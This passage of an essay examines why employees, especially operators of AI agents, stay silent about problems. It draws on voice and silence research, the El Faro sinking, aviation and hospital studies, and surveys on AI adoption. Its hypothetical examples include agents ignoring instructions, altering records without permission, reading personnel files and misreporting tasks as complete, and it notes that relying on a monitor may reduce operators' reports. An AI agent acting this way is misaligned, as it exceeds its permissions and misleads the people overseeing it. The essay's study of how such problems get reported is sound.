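An effortless reporting form would not be enough to get this operator to speak up, because effort was a small part of what discouraged them. The last row shows that futility alone can keep the operator silent, even with no risk of a penalty, because the expected benefit is less than the effort of reporting when p is below 0.02. An operator who was certain of getting results would speak up even with a 32 percent chance of the same penalty.

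The decision depends on what the operator believes p and q to be, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Milliken and colleagues pointed to research showing that frightened people more easily remember information that fits their fear, and so may overestimate the danger. In this example, an operator who correctly judged q to be 0.02 would speak up, but would stay silent if fear raised that estimate to 0.05.

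Operators also have little evidence to go on. Suppose the true values of p and q are 0.1 and 0.05, and each operator has seen five colleagues make reports. About 59 percent of operators will have seen no report lead to action (0.9^5 ≈ 0.59), and may conclude that reporting is useless. About 23 percent will have seen at least one colleague penalized (1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 0.23). If they take one in five as the true risk, q × C rises from 15 to 60.

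UNLEASH's *Psychological safety gaps are quietly breaking workplace AI* (2026), an opinion piece, similarly argues that employees judge whether it is safe to report AI problems by what happens to the first few people who do. Once most people have stopped reporting, nobody sees anything that might change their mind. This is one way the shared beliefs Morrison and Milliken described could outlast the manager who caused them by years.

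### Why voice and silence are not opposites

A manager who knows how often someone speaks up still knows almost nothing about how much that person withholds. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined earlier studies in a meta-analysis and found a correlation of only −0.15 between voice (speaking up) and silence (withholding), which means the two share about 2 percent of their variation.

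This does not contradict the inequality. Sherf and colleagues explained that voice and silence are opposites for a single issue but can be independent across many issues. Suppose one operator notices 20 problems in a month, reports ten and stays quiet about ten. Another notices four, reports two and stays quiet about two. The first operator has more voice and more silence than the second. Anthropic's staff routinely report odd behavior by its models, which is evidence of voice, but the company can't infer from those reports how much staff keep to themselves.

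Another of their findings is harder to reconcile with a single calculation. Sherf and colleagues compared psychological safety with perceived impact, the belief that speaking up can change something:

| | Share due to perceived impact | Share due to psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Voice** | 67% | 28% |
| **Silence** | 11% | 85% |

The percentages are shares of the variation that the researchers' statistical model explained, not of all the variation between people. The figures for silence also come from fewer respondents, about 12,500 compared with more than 50,000 for voice. Still, the contrast is large. If everyone simply compared p × B with q × C + e, a change that increased voice should reduce silence about the same problems.

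Sherf and colleagues explained the contrast with two psychological systems, one for pursuing rewards and one for avoiding threats. Hope of achieving something encourages people to speak, while a sense of danger makes them hold back. The inequality can be adapted to this idea by splitting it into two conditions:

p × B > e and q × C < L

L is the greatest expected penalty that the operator will accept, whatever the possible benefit. Suppose L is 10 and the other numbers are as before. The expected benefit of 10 is still more than 2, so the operator has a good enough reason to speak, but the expected penalty of 15 is too high. Doubling p doesn't change the decision, because a better chance of success can no longer compensate for danger as it could in the original inequality. Halving q lowers the expected penalty to 7.5, and the operator speaks. The split version is only a sketch, but it shows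 why a company might get more suggestions by acting on them and still not hear about the problems that frighten people.

The finding also seems at odds with the Cornell survey, in which more people blamed their silence on futility than on fear, but the two measured different things. The survey counted the reasons people gave, whereas Sherf and colleagues looked at how people who withheld a lot differed from those who withheld little. If a sense of futility is widespread in a workplace, it may be a common reason for silence without explaining why one employee is more silent than another. People who have given up on being heard may also stop thinking of themselves as withholding what they notice.

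Sherf and colleagues then followed people for six months. Perceived impact and psychological safety predicted later voice and silence, but not the reverse. This makes it less likely that speaking up or staying silent shaped those perceptions, though something else, such as a new manager, could still have affected all four.

Morrison's *Employee Voice and Silence: Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2023) reviewed 158 papers from leading journals and treated this result as a serious challenge to the field, because researchers had often assumed that whatever increases voice must reduce silence. It also describes a 33-country study of why people stay silent. In countries where people more readily accept differences in power, employees reported more silence out of resignation and to protect others, but not more out of fear. This is further evidence that fear and futility need separate attention.

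Staying silent may also harm the operator, which the inequality leaves out. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) combined 84 studies with 34,975 participants. More silence and less voice went with more burnout, with an overall correlation of 0.36. If silence is exhausting, the operator has another reason to speak, and in the original example a harm from silence above 7 would change the decision to speaking up. But burnout could also cause silence, because exhausted people may have less energy to raise problems.

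### Self-reports and habit

Most of this research relies on people describing their own behavior, and much of it measures everything at about the same time. Someone who is unhappy at work may report low safety, little influence and a lot of silence, even if none of these caused the others. Experiments are better at separating cause from effect. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan. They found that a sense of powerlessness increased silence, while a more open listener reduced it. The experiment and the surveys agree, which strengthens the finding, although laboratory participants have no career at stake.

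The standard questionnaires also fit operators imperfectly. According to Morrison's 2023 review, they don't cover speaking up about misconduct, harassment or fraud. Many studies concern suggestions for improvement, whereas an operator who reports that an agent ignored an instruction is pointing out a problem. The 2014 review found that psychological safety matters more for raising problems than for making suggestions. Raising problems also tends to make people more anxious, while making suggestions makes them proud. Research on suggestions may therefore understate how much fear affects operators.

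A deeper objection is that the inequality describes someone who weighs whether a report is worth the trouble, and many people never make that calculation. An operator who believes that nobody should raise a problem without a solution rules out reporting before thinking about p or q. Another may have used workarounds so often that they seem like part of the job.

Habit also makes people slow to respond when conditions improve. If a company starts acting on half of all reports instead of a tenth, the inequality implies that many more operators would speak up. But operators who have stopped considering whether to report may not notice the change. They might still answer if someone asked them whether an agent had done anything unexpected that day.

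## How rank keeps people quiet

A recording shows what people said to a superior at the time and what they told a colleague a few minutes later, whereas a survey about their silence relies on memory. One of the fullest recordings comes from El Faro, a US cargo ship that sank near the Bahamas during Hurricane Joaquin on October 1, 2015, killing all 33 people on board. In August 2016, searchers recovered the ship's voyage data recorder from about 15,000 feet of water. It held the last 26 hours of conversation on the bridge.

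The officers on watch that night noticed the danger and reported it to their captain, which is further than many warnings get. But the authority gradient on board was steep. A captain has the final word on a ship's course, and his officers are trained to carry out his decisions. The recording shows how this affected the way they spoke and what they did after he turned them down.

### Three calls to the captain

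El Faro left Jacksonville, Florida, for San Juan, Puerto Rico, on the evening of September 29. The US Coast Guard's *Steam Ship El Faro (O.N. 561732) Sinking and Loss of the Vessel* (2017) describes how the captain and the chief mate, his second-in-command, moved the route south the next evening to keep away from the storm. The chief mate proposed going even farther, around another island, but the captain thought this unnecessary and preferred a route with one course change instead of two. He left the bridge at about 8 p.m. and told the third mate, the most junior of the three mates, that he would be awake for most of the watch. The bridge recorder did not pick up his voice again until 4:09 a.m.

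At 11:05 p.m. the third mate rang the captain's cabin with a new forecast. He apologised for waking him, said the hurricane was moving toward their route, and suggested twice that the captain might want to look at the report. Eight minutes later he rang again to say that at 4 a.m. the ship would be 22 miles from the centre of the hurricane, which was still strengthening. He said they could turn south at 2 a.m. to increase the distance. The captain stayed in his cabin and kept to the planned course.

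The second mate took over at midnight and worked out her own route to the south. At 1:15 a.m. she heard on the radio that Joaquin had become a category 3 hurricane, and five minutes later she called the captain to suggest turning at 2 a.m. Afterward she told the sailor at the wheel, "he said to run it", and within minutes she ordered the course the captain had planned.

The captain had older information than the people calling him. He relied mainly on weather files sent to his own email account. According to the NTSB's *Sinking of the US Cargo Vessel El Faro*, a digest from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the hurricane data in these files were typically six hours old on arrival and older by the time he downloaded them. When he opened one at 4:45 a.m., its data were almost 12 hours old. A satellite terminal on the bridge printed current forecasts with little delay.

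The officers also had nobody to turn to who was likely to overrule him. An executive at TOTE, the company that operated the ship, told investigators that nobody there formally oversaw navigation. The US Coast Guard later recommended a system for crew members to report urgent dangers anonymously to the company's designated safety contact on shore or to the Coast Guard.

### Softened speech

People often soften what they say to a superior. They apologise, play down their own judgment, give a fact without its conclusion or present a recommendation as one option among several. The transcript of the bridge audio, *Voyage Data Recorder*, makes this unusually easy to see, because the same officers also talked to the sailors who were steering:

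| Officer | To the captain | To a sailor |
|---|---|---|
| Third mate, on the forecast | "thought you might wanna take a look at it" | "I have a feeling like something bad is gunna happen" |
| Third mate, on passing 22 miles from the centre | "of course I'd want you to verify what I'm seeing" | "this doesn't even sound right" |
| Second mate, on the planned course | "it isn't lookin' good right now" | "nooope", when he wondered if it was the right path |

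The second mate also changed how she described her alternative. She had told the sailor that the southern route would stay five miles from any shallow water, which was enough room, but in the audible part of her call to the captain, she said it would go through "all these shallow areas." The recording has gaps, so she may have mentioned the five miles too. If she didn't, the captain heard the main objection to her plan without her answer to it.

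The third mate doesn't sound timid. Less than two hours before his first call, he told a sailor that he pointed out unsafe practices all the time and sometimes got into trouble for it. If he saw a problem such as a rusty rail, he would first mention it to the boatswain, who runs the deck crew, then wait a week or two and speak to the chief mate in private. If still nothing happened, he would raise it at a safety meeting, where it would go into the minutes and get fixed "like magic." The sailor had learned from such meetings to keep his mouth shut.

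The third mate's method respects everyone's rank and seems to have worked for rails. It takes weeks, though, and the hurricane was five hours away. He was right to ring the captain directly, but he still spoke as cautiously as if he could raise the matter again next week.

Softening makes urgent and routine messages sound alike. Suppose a captain gets 20 calls a year saying that he might want to look at the weather, and one of them concerns a mortal danger. Judging by the words alone, he would see a 5 percent chance that he needs to get up. In his second call, the third mate could have stated the same facts more plainly by saying, "On this course we'll be 22 miles from the eye at four. I recommend turning south at two, and I need you on the bridge." The captain would then also have known how worried the officer was and what he wanted.

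It is uncertain whether plainer words would have saved the ship. The captain heard the distance and the time, and two officers separately proposed turning south. The NTSB wrote that they had "suggested or hinted" at disagreement and had deferred to the captain's authority and experience when they could have been more assertive. But it held the captain more responsible, because calls from two officers should at least have brought him back to the bridge. The probable cause in the NTSB's summary of its *Sinking of the Freight Vessel El Faro* investigation includes the captain's insufficient action to avoid the hurricane and his failure to use the most current weather information, but does not mention how his officers spoke.

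We also know the captain's side of the calls only from what the officers repeated afterwards, because the recorder captured only voices on the bridge. He seems to have been polite, since the third mate ended his second call with "you're welcome", presumably because the captain had just thanked him. But a superior can thank someone for a warning and still give it very little weight.

After the captain turned down the second mate's suggestion, she did not ring him again during her watch. The sailor saw unexplained flashes near the bow at 1:43 a.m. and heard clanking at 2:11. The off-course alarm went off at about 2:54 and sounded more often after 3:20. The US Coast Guard found that nobody told the captain about any of this at the time. The second mate's handover to the chief mate lasted less than three minutes, and she did not mention the flashes or the trouble with the autopilot. Tiredness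 may explain part of her silence, as she had slept badly and was counting the minutes to the end of her watch. But she also had reason to think that the captain had made up his mind, and each new sign was less dramatic than the category 3 hurricane that had not got him out of bed.

We can't judge how often rank silences people from a single shipwreck. We have this transcript because the ship sank, and nobody transcribes the many nights when a captain takes a hint and changes course.

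### Airline crews and hospital units

Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, asked 1,751 airline pilots and cabin crew about occasions when they had felt they should speak up. They had stayed silent on half of those occasions, mainly because they feared damaging relationships, feared punishment or were under operational pressure, such as the need to leave on time. Airlines had already spent decades training crews to communicate across ranks. That had not solved the problem, although silence might have been even more common without it.

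Silence was highest among first officers, who fly beside the captain, and pursers, who lead the cabin crew. This is surprising if silence simply increases as rank falls, because pursers outrank the other flight attendants and first officers are qualified pilots. It may be because both deal directly with the captain. A flight attendant can take a worry to the purser, who then has to decide whether to bother the captain with it. First officers also share a small cockpit with the captain for hours, where a quarrel would be hard to escape. If this explanation is right, warnings are most likely to stop one step below the person who can act on them.

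The "half" depends on which occasions people remembered and counted. Someone may forget a small remark that the captain accepted at once but remember for years a silence that led to a near miss, which would make silence look too common. People who stay quiet out of habit, though, may not think of those moments as chances to speak up. Bienefeld and Grote also found that the reasons for silence differed between occupational groups, so one airline-wide average can't explain why first officers stay quiet.

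*PS in Aviation (Special Edition)*, an overview of research on cockpit communication, concludes that differences in power have more effect than gender or culture on whether crew members speak up, and that even experienced crew members stay silent when the difference is large. The best-known example is the 1977 collision of two Boeing 747s on Tenerife, which killed 583 people. HuffPost lists the apparent reluctance of less experienced crew members to contradict a captain as one of the contributing factors.

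Hospitals also rank professions. In *Making It Safe* (2006), Nembhard and Edmondson found that doctors in newborn intensive care units felt psychologically safer than nurses, who felt safer than respiratory therapists. The gap was narrower where the unit's leaders invited and appreciated other people's views. A manager who finds it easy to speak up in a team is therefore a poor judge of how safe its most junior member feels.

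### What rank changes in the decision

Most obviously, rank raises the penalty that junior people expect for speaking up. A superior can influence evaluations, promotions and shifts, and a junior person usually has more to lose from a bad relationship than the superior does. On El Faro, the company was choosing crews for its new ships and had not selected any of the bridge officers on board. At about 7 p.m. on the last evening, the chief mate told the captain that he was "in line for the choppin' block", and the captain replied that he was too. Nothing in the recording suggests that the captain threatened anyone over the ship's course, but worry about losing a job can make an officer careful about what he says even without a threat.

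Rank also makes people doubt what they know. The third mate qualified his reading of the forecast with "if I'm lookin' at this right" and told the sailor he might be "turnin' into a chicken little." After the captain reassured him that they would be on the safer side of the storm, the mate said he trusted the captain but added almost immediately that the plan didn't sound right.

Such deference can be reasonable. Suppose that a junior officer judges a danger correctly 80 percent of the time and a captain 90 percent. If they make their mistakes independently, danger and safety are equally likely beforehand, and the two disagree, then the chance that the junior is right is

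(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.31

The captain is more likely to be right. But if old data reduce the captain's accuracy to 60 percent, the same calculation gives the junior a 73 percent chance. Rank is a useful clue to who knows more when both people have seen the same evidence, but it can badly mislead when they haven't. The third mate was close to noticing this when he told the second mate at the handover that other sources differed greatly from the forecast they had been using.

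Even a 31 percent chance that the ship is heading into a hurricane is a good reason for a captain to climb the stairs and look. A junior person who asks "Am I more likely to be right than my boss?" will stay silent too often. A better question is whether the chance of being right is high enough to justify a few minutes of the boss's time.

Finally, rank affects who seems entitled to judge. The third mate supplied figures, mentioned an option and left the conclusion to the captain, as though drawing it was outside his job. This is hard to separate from self-doubt, but an officer can be sure that the course is dangerous and still feel that it isn't his place to say so.

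Morrison, See and Pan linked silence to how powerful people feel, which can also differ from their official rank. Two third mates might therefore behave differently under different captains, or even under the same captain if only one of them had seen him change his mind.

Hierarchy is useful because someone has to decide, and a crew that reopened every decision in a storm would be dangerous too. When the ship had lost propulsion and was flooding, someone, probably the third mate, said, "tell me what to do". Obedience was useful by then, but five hours earlier there had been time to argue at very little risk.

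### When a senior manager chose the agent

Although an AI agent has no rank of its own, a senior manager may have chosen it. Reporting that the agent changed records without permission can then sound like criticism of the manager's judgment, even if the operator only wants the records restored.

The same gap in information probably exists with AI agents. A manager may see monthly totals and a summary of completed tasks, while the operator sees the actions that went wrong. The captain of El Faro was in a similar position. At 5:16 a.m., on the bridge, he remarked that the storm sounded much worse there than below, where it was "just a lullaby". Senior people are often further from the evidence, and they may not know how much they are missing unless someone tells them.

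Operators have less reason to defer to rank than a ship's junior officers do. A captain's rank reflects years at sea, so a junior officer has some reason to trust his reading of a storm, but a finance director's rank is little evidence that an agent followed its instructions last night. An operator may still assume that the director, or the technical staff who advised the director, must have considered the problem. Operators who don't understand how the agent works may be especially likely to blame themselves and report "I may have set this up wrong" when the log shows that the agent ignored a clear instruction.

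The captain also had less to reverse than a manager who has announced a new system to colleagues. He had already adjusted his route twice, and turning south would have been a third adjustment. This difference could make operators expect a worse reception, but many reports require much less than abandoning the system, and a manager may be glad to hear about a fault while it is still easy to fix.

Office workers have some advantages over a ship's crew. An operator can attach the log to a message and let someone else read it, without having to wake anybody or find the right words on the telephone. The operator may also be able to tell a security team or another manager. But delay can be more harmful, because an agent can do a great deal of damage in the week or two that the third mate would have waited between speaking to the boatswain and speaking to the chief mate.

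Another AI model might be able to raise the objection instead of the operator. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in small teams where a scripted colleague pushed for an unsafe shortcut. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 93 to 98 percent of these tests, counting only tasks they could solve alone. The models weren't risking a promotion, so this is weak evidence about people. And if a model does object, a junior employee may be the one who sees the objection and has to decide whether to take it to the boss.

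The largest difference is physical danger. El Faro's officers would share the consequences of the captain's decision, and the sailor at the wheel had already thought about laying out his immersion suit and life jacket. They had about as strong a reason to speak plainly as anyone could, yet they still softened their warnings. An operator who sees an agent alter a customer's record is probably in no physical danger, and so has much less reason to challenge a superior. But the penalty for doing so may also be milder, and an office has none of the traditions that surround a captain. We therefore can't use studies of ships, cockpits and hospitals to estimate how many operators will keep quiet, but they give little reason to expect that a problem's seriousness alone will make a junior employee speak bluntly.

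## Why AI deployments add reasons to stay silent

The officers on El Faro could change the ship's course only by persuading the captain. An operator whose AI agent does something odd can usually close the session and run the task again, which is quicker than persuading someone. This makes it easy to stay silent even when the boss is approachable. Working with AI agents discourages reports in other ways too.

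### Running it again

Some of the best evidence on quick fixes comes from *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), which draws on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals. The researchers recorded 166 problems, such as missing supplies or broken equipment, and 28 errors. For 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. Nurses did more for only 7 percent, even though the researchers counted anything that drew attention to the problem, such as mentioning it to a manager.

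One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift and took some from another unit. "Working around problems is just part of my job," she said. She took extra for her colleagues, which may have left the other unit short. Nobody responsible for the linen learned that there was too little of it.

These nurses were not careless. Apart from the first hospital, Tucker and Edmondson had deliberately looked for places known for excellent nursing. Seven of the nine nurses they asked said they felt gratified when they worked around an obstacle. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), the most experienced nurses were especially good at solving problems quickly, but they also rarely dealt with the causes. Coping with failures that the hospital could have prevented took an average of 33 minutes in an eight-hour shift, which was easy to overlook.

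Rerunning an agent is even easier than fetching linen. It often works, because agents behave somewhat differently from run to run, so the operator may conclude that the problem has gone away. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions once in 1,000 runs, and 200 operators each run it ten times a day. The company will have about two incidents a day, but each operator will see one only about every 100 working days, and the next run will almost certainly be fine. Each operator can reasonably call it a glitch, given what they have seen. If operators report 7 percent of incidents, the company will receive about one report every seven working days, during which about 14 incidents will happen.

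Nurses also tended to ask for help from people they were close to instead of those best placed to correct the problem. They did this for 42 percent of the problems, partly to protect their reputation for competence. An operator may similarly ask the colleague at the next desk, who suggests giving the agent a firmer instruction. The team that maintains the agent then doesn't learn about the problem.

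The comparison with nurses has limits. An operator can often spare five minutes to write a message, even when a nurse with a patient waiting could not. About a third of the observation took place at one small hospital, although the pattern was similar at all nine. Large losses are also harder to hide with a workaround, because rerunning a task can't bring back a deleted database. Workarounds mostly hide small incidents, which could serve as warnings before a large loss.

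### When several people know

An operator who thinks a problem is worth reporting may assume that a colleague has already reported it. This is the voice bystander effect, and it grows as more colleagues know about the problem. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) tested it in three studies. The first surveyed 132 employees and their managers at a large electronics company, and the other two were experiments, one with 163 students and one with 440 working adults, according to the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business.

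The researchers' explanation is that people feel less responsible when others share the responsibility. Each person thinks the others know just as much and could just as easily go to management, so taking on the trouble and risk seems unnecessary. The effect held after the researchers accounted for whether people thought speaking up was safe and would make a difference. A company could therefore reduce employees' fear and sense of futility and still not hear about a problem they all know about.

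A simple calculation shows how extra watchers can make a report less likely. If n people each speak up with probability p, and they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| People who saw it | Chance that each speaks up | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 97% |
| 4 | 0.205 | 60% |
| 4 | 0.15 | 48% |

Four watchers are much better than one if each is as willing to speak up as a person watching alone, but worse than one if each person's willingness falls below about 0.205, roughly a third of the lone watcher's. The figures in the table are illustrative. Hussain and colleagues' main finding was about each person's willingness to speak up, so it does not show that larger groups report less overall.

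Assuming that people decide independently also overstates the chance that someone in the group will report. If all four take their cue from the same experienced colleague, they may all speak up or all stay silent, and the chance of a report could be as low as 15 percent.

Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when a person's colleagues get on well with their managers, and they reported evidence for this. An operator who knows that a teammate talks to the boss every morning has more reason to think the boss already knows about a problem, even though good relationships should make it easier to speak. Managers who are close to a few members of a team may therefore hear less from the rest.

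Companies often place agents where several people can see their output. An agent may post in a shared channel, edit code that a whole team uses, or send a daily summary to 20 people. The more people see a strange message from an agent, the more plausible it seems to each of them that someone else has dealt with it.

### Does a monitor count as a bystander?

Operators may also leave reporting to software. Operators who hear that an automated monitor checks everything the agent does could easily think a report would only repeat what the company already knows. OpenAI found that its monitor had flagged every case its employees reported, which would strengthen this belief.

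This is a guess, since Hussain and colleagues studied how people respond to other people. An operator who expects the monitor to flag an incident may instead report it at once, because staying silent would look bad when someone reads the alert.

Even if the guess is right, a good monitor would probably still be worth having. Suppose that agents misbehave 1,000 times in front of an operator, that the monitor catches 90 percent of the cases, and that operators' reporting falls from 50 percent to 20 percent once they know about it:

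| | Cases that reach the company | Cases the monitor misses | Missed cases that operators report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No monitor** | 500 | – | – |
| **Monitor, operators report as before** | 950 | 100 | 50 |
| **Monitor, operators rely on it** | 920 | 100 | 20 |

The company learns of far more incidents with the monitor than without it. However, it no longer hears about 30 cases because operators rely on the software. The monitor could not recognise any of these cases, so they would have taught the company the most about the monitor's weaknesses. They may also be the most serious, if the monitor is worst at recognising the subtlest behavior.

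A company could test this fairly cheaply by telling a random half of its operators that a monitor checks every action, and telling the rest that software checks some actions but the company relies on them to report anything unexpected. It would then plant the same harmless violations in both groups and compare the reports. Both descriptions would have to be true, so the company might need to run the monitor differently for each group.

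### Who gets the blame

Reporting an agent's misbehavior also draws attention to the operator who was using it. Whoever reads the report will probably first ask what the operator told the agent to do and whether the operator approved the action. An operator who has been clicking "yes" without reading may be uncomfortable answering. The log that proves what the agent did may also show the approval, with the operator's name and the time.

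Tucker and Edmondson thought that people could discuss problems such as missing supplies more easily than errors, because problems carry less stigma. By that reasoning, an agent's fault should be easier to discuss than an operator's own error. But an operator who wrote the agent's instructions can't easily be sure that the instructions weren't at fault, and a manager may suspect that they were.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this kind of misplaced blame, which she describes in a 2019 article, *Moral Crumple Zones*. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the technology's reputation, even when the operator had little control. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant,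 where a light on the control panel led operators to think a valve had closed when it was stuck open. An office worker who approves an agent's payments is in a similar position, formally responsible for each decision but with little information about it.

Who is at fault for an AI incident varies. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort 1,256 incidents from a public database and identified 286 that had happened at work. They compared the traits of the AI systems involved with those that workers and developers said they would want for the same tasks. When an incident resulted from a trait workers didn't want, such as speed where they wanted explanations, developers preferred that trait in about three-quarters of cases. The developers surveyed had not necessarily built the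 systems, so this is weak evidence about who caused any particular incident, but it is a reason not to start by assuming that the operator did.

Managers may also trust employees less for using AI, even when nothing has gone wrong. Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker published six studies of this effect in *The Leadership Quarterly* in 2026. In one experiment, supervisors knew whether an employee had used AI and decided whether to trust the employee's report without judging its quality. They trusted 68 percent of employees who had worked without AI and 24 percent of those who had used it (Tangermann, 2026, *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*).

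Five of the studies were economic games in which participants' earnings depended on whom they trusted, according to the Israeli science site Hayadan. The sixth looked at academic supervisors assessing real work by graduate students. The result is harder to dismiss as idle opinion because the studies involved real money and real students. A separate set of 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, described by two of the researchers in an article carried by the University of Arizona (2025), also found that people had less trust in those who admitted using AI.

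Accounts of the Leadership Quarterly studies differ on whether employees still lose trust when an employer explicitly encourages AI. Tangermann writes that they do, whereas Hayadan reports that the loss shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. Both could be partly right, because a loss too small to detect reliably may still exist. Hayadan adds that merely permitting AI did not prevent the loss of trust.

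None of these experiments asked anyone to report a misbehaving agent. When an engineer's job is to supervise an agent, reporting it reveals nothing new about whether AI was involved. The findings probably matter more for an employee whose manager doesn't know how much of the work an agent did, because reporting the fault would also reveal the agent's share of the work.

Employees who use an agent without permission have even more reason to stay silent, because reporting its misbehavior means admitting that they broke a rule. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* describes a survey by WRITER, a company that sells AI agents, in which 16 percent of employees said they used AI systems that their employer had explicitly banned. More than a third had put confidential or sensitive company information into public AI tools. A strict ban may therefore keep a company from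 learning about problems with the agents it trusts least.

Permanent records could add to the fear of blame. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, propose that organisations record the cases in which their usual rules fail, so that AI systems can learn the exceptions. They acknowledge that people may become less candid if a lasting record of failures names those involved. The paper is theoretical and does not test this, but the concern is plausible. An operator who would tell a colleague about a mistake may not want to enter it in a database that future managers can search.

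Fear of blame can also be a reason to report, though. If an agent has sent the wrong invoice to 500 customers, somebody will find out by the afternoon, and the operator will look better for reporting it in the morning. This fear is most likely to keep people quiet when they think nobody else will notice the mistake.

### Pressure to use AI

An operator who criticises an agent may seem to be against AI in general. This matters more when a company judges staff partly on their enthusiasm for AI. In the same survey, 77 percent of executives said that employees who refused to become proficient in AI would not be considered for promotion or leadership roles, and 60 percent planned to lay off people who couldn't or wouldn't use it (WRITER, 2026).

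WRITER's headline reported that second figure as 60 percent of companies, but the survey counted executives. WRITER also sells AI agents, so it benefits if its customers believe everyone else is pushing ahead. Even so, an employee who hears such a threat may keep quiet without knowing how many executives mean it.

The way the survey counted "sabotage" can make caution look like opposition. Fortune (2026) reported that 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. WRITER's examples of sabotage included entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. Using public or unapproved tools could leak a client's data, but refusing to use AI could describe an operator who stopped using an agent because it kept ignoring instructions. A manager who puts all three in one category may treat that operator as a culprit instead of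 asking what the agent did.

HRreview also says the survey report warned that workers might stay silent for fear of looking resistant to innovation. Some operators will probably try to avoid that impression by praising the agent before they criticise it, much as the officers on El Faro softened their warnings. If a message begins with how much time the agent saves and ends by mentioning, as "one small thing", that the agent has been reading personnel files, the recipient may not realise the problem is serious.

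WRITER found that 64 percent of chief executives feared losing their jobs if they failed to lead their organisations through the change to AI. That fear gives them a personal reason to prefer good news about agents, and employees may sense this without being told to keep quiet.

Managers and executives may also trust AI more than the employees who work with it. *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* (Batchelder, 2026) reports a survey of 5,002 workers who use AI, conducted by the workplace research firm Charter. A third of managers and executives trusted AI over their own judgment, compared with 16.3 percent of employees. If an agent's summary describes a task as complete and the operator disagrees, the manager may be more likely than the operator's colleagues to believe the summary.

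Pressure to use AI can also make people less willing to ask questions. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) describes a survey by Use.ai of 10,417 working adults in North America, Europe, Australia and Latin America. Fifty-six percent said AI had made it feel riskier to admit they didn't know something at work. The share was 71 percent among workers aged 18 to 29 and 44 percent among those aged 45 and over. Forty-nine percent of all respondents said managers and colleagues expected them to have asked AI first.

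The survey wasn't about faults in AI, but a warning about an agent often starts as a question. "Is it supposed to have access to this folder?" is a useful question from a new employee, but asking it admits ignorance. An employee who asks an AI model instead may get a reassuring answer even though the model doesn't know the company's rules, and no colleague will learn that the agent opened the folder.

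Not every company pushes AI on its staff. Tangermann describes a chief executive who banned AI-written internal messages after receiving too many of them, and another who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT text. Managers at such a company might welcome a complaint about an agent but not an admission of having used one. Operators have to work out which attitude their managers hold, which is difficult when managers demand more AI one month and complain about its quality the next.

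### Contractors

Contractors who review agents' transcripts or rate models' answers have further reasons to be careful. A company can end a contractor's assignment or offer less work next month without giving a reason. The contractor may never learn whether a complaint was the cause, and neither will colleagues who are trying to judge whether it is safe to speak. Contractors can therefore fear retaliation even from a company that has no wish to punish anyone.

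Confidentiality terms make it harder for contractors to get advice. An employee who is unsure about an agent's behavior can usually describe it to someone on another team. A contractor who has promised not to discuss the work may not know whether they can talk to a colleague on another project, or even to the client's own safety staff. If the contract is unclear, the safest choice for the contractor is to stay silent. Whatever legal protection the contractor has may be little reassurance if they can't afford to lose next month's work.

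A dispute at Appen, a firm that supplied Google with raters, shows why contractors might worry about speaking up. In 2023 a rater wrote to the US Congress that the speed at which raters had to work could make Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, dangerous. Within weeks, Appen dismissed the rater and several colleagues, citing business conditions. The Alphabet Workers Union, which represents some of Google's staff and contractors, called it retaliation. The workers had also been campaigning over pay and conditions, so the case doesn't show that Appen dismissed anyone for a warning about AI. Writing to Congress is also whistleblowing, which differs from reporting a problem internally. But other raters would have seen a colleague speak publicly about the quality of the work and then lose the job.

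Contractors may also have less reason to think that a report will achieve anything. They often see one conversation at a time, without knowing what happened before it or what the client did afterwards. If the company restricts an agent's access a month after a report, an employee might notice, but a contractor whose project has ended will not.

### Surveys about reporting AI problems

WRITER's survey comes closest to measuring how many employees would keep quiet about a problem with AI. Twenty-eight percent said they had seen AI tools produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased at work. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behavior internally for fear of retaliation, while 90 percent of executives believed employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI.

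WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees conducted between December 17, 2025 and January 25, 2026. The employees were non-technical staff who used AI at work, so the results leave out the engineers who supervise coding agents. The questions also covered any harmful output from an AI tool, so a biased paragraph from a chatbot would count even though it isn't agent misbehavior.

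The gap between executives and employees is probably smaller than it looks. If three in ten employees feel unsafe, up to seven in ten may feel safe, so an executive who says that employees are comfortable could be right about most of them. The executives and employees may also have worked for different companies. But the employee who saw the agent do something dangerous may still be one of those who feel unsafe.

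The figures also don't show how many people stayed silent. About 336 employees had seen a harmful output and about 360 felt unsafe reporting one, but the published results don't give the overlap, which could be anywhere from zero to 336 people. If seeing a harmful output and feeling unsafe reporting one were unrelated, the overlap would be about 100 people, or 8 percent of the employees. Some of those 100 may have reported the problem despite their fear, and some employees who felt safe may have stayed silent because they thought reporting wasn't worth the trouble.

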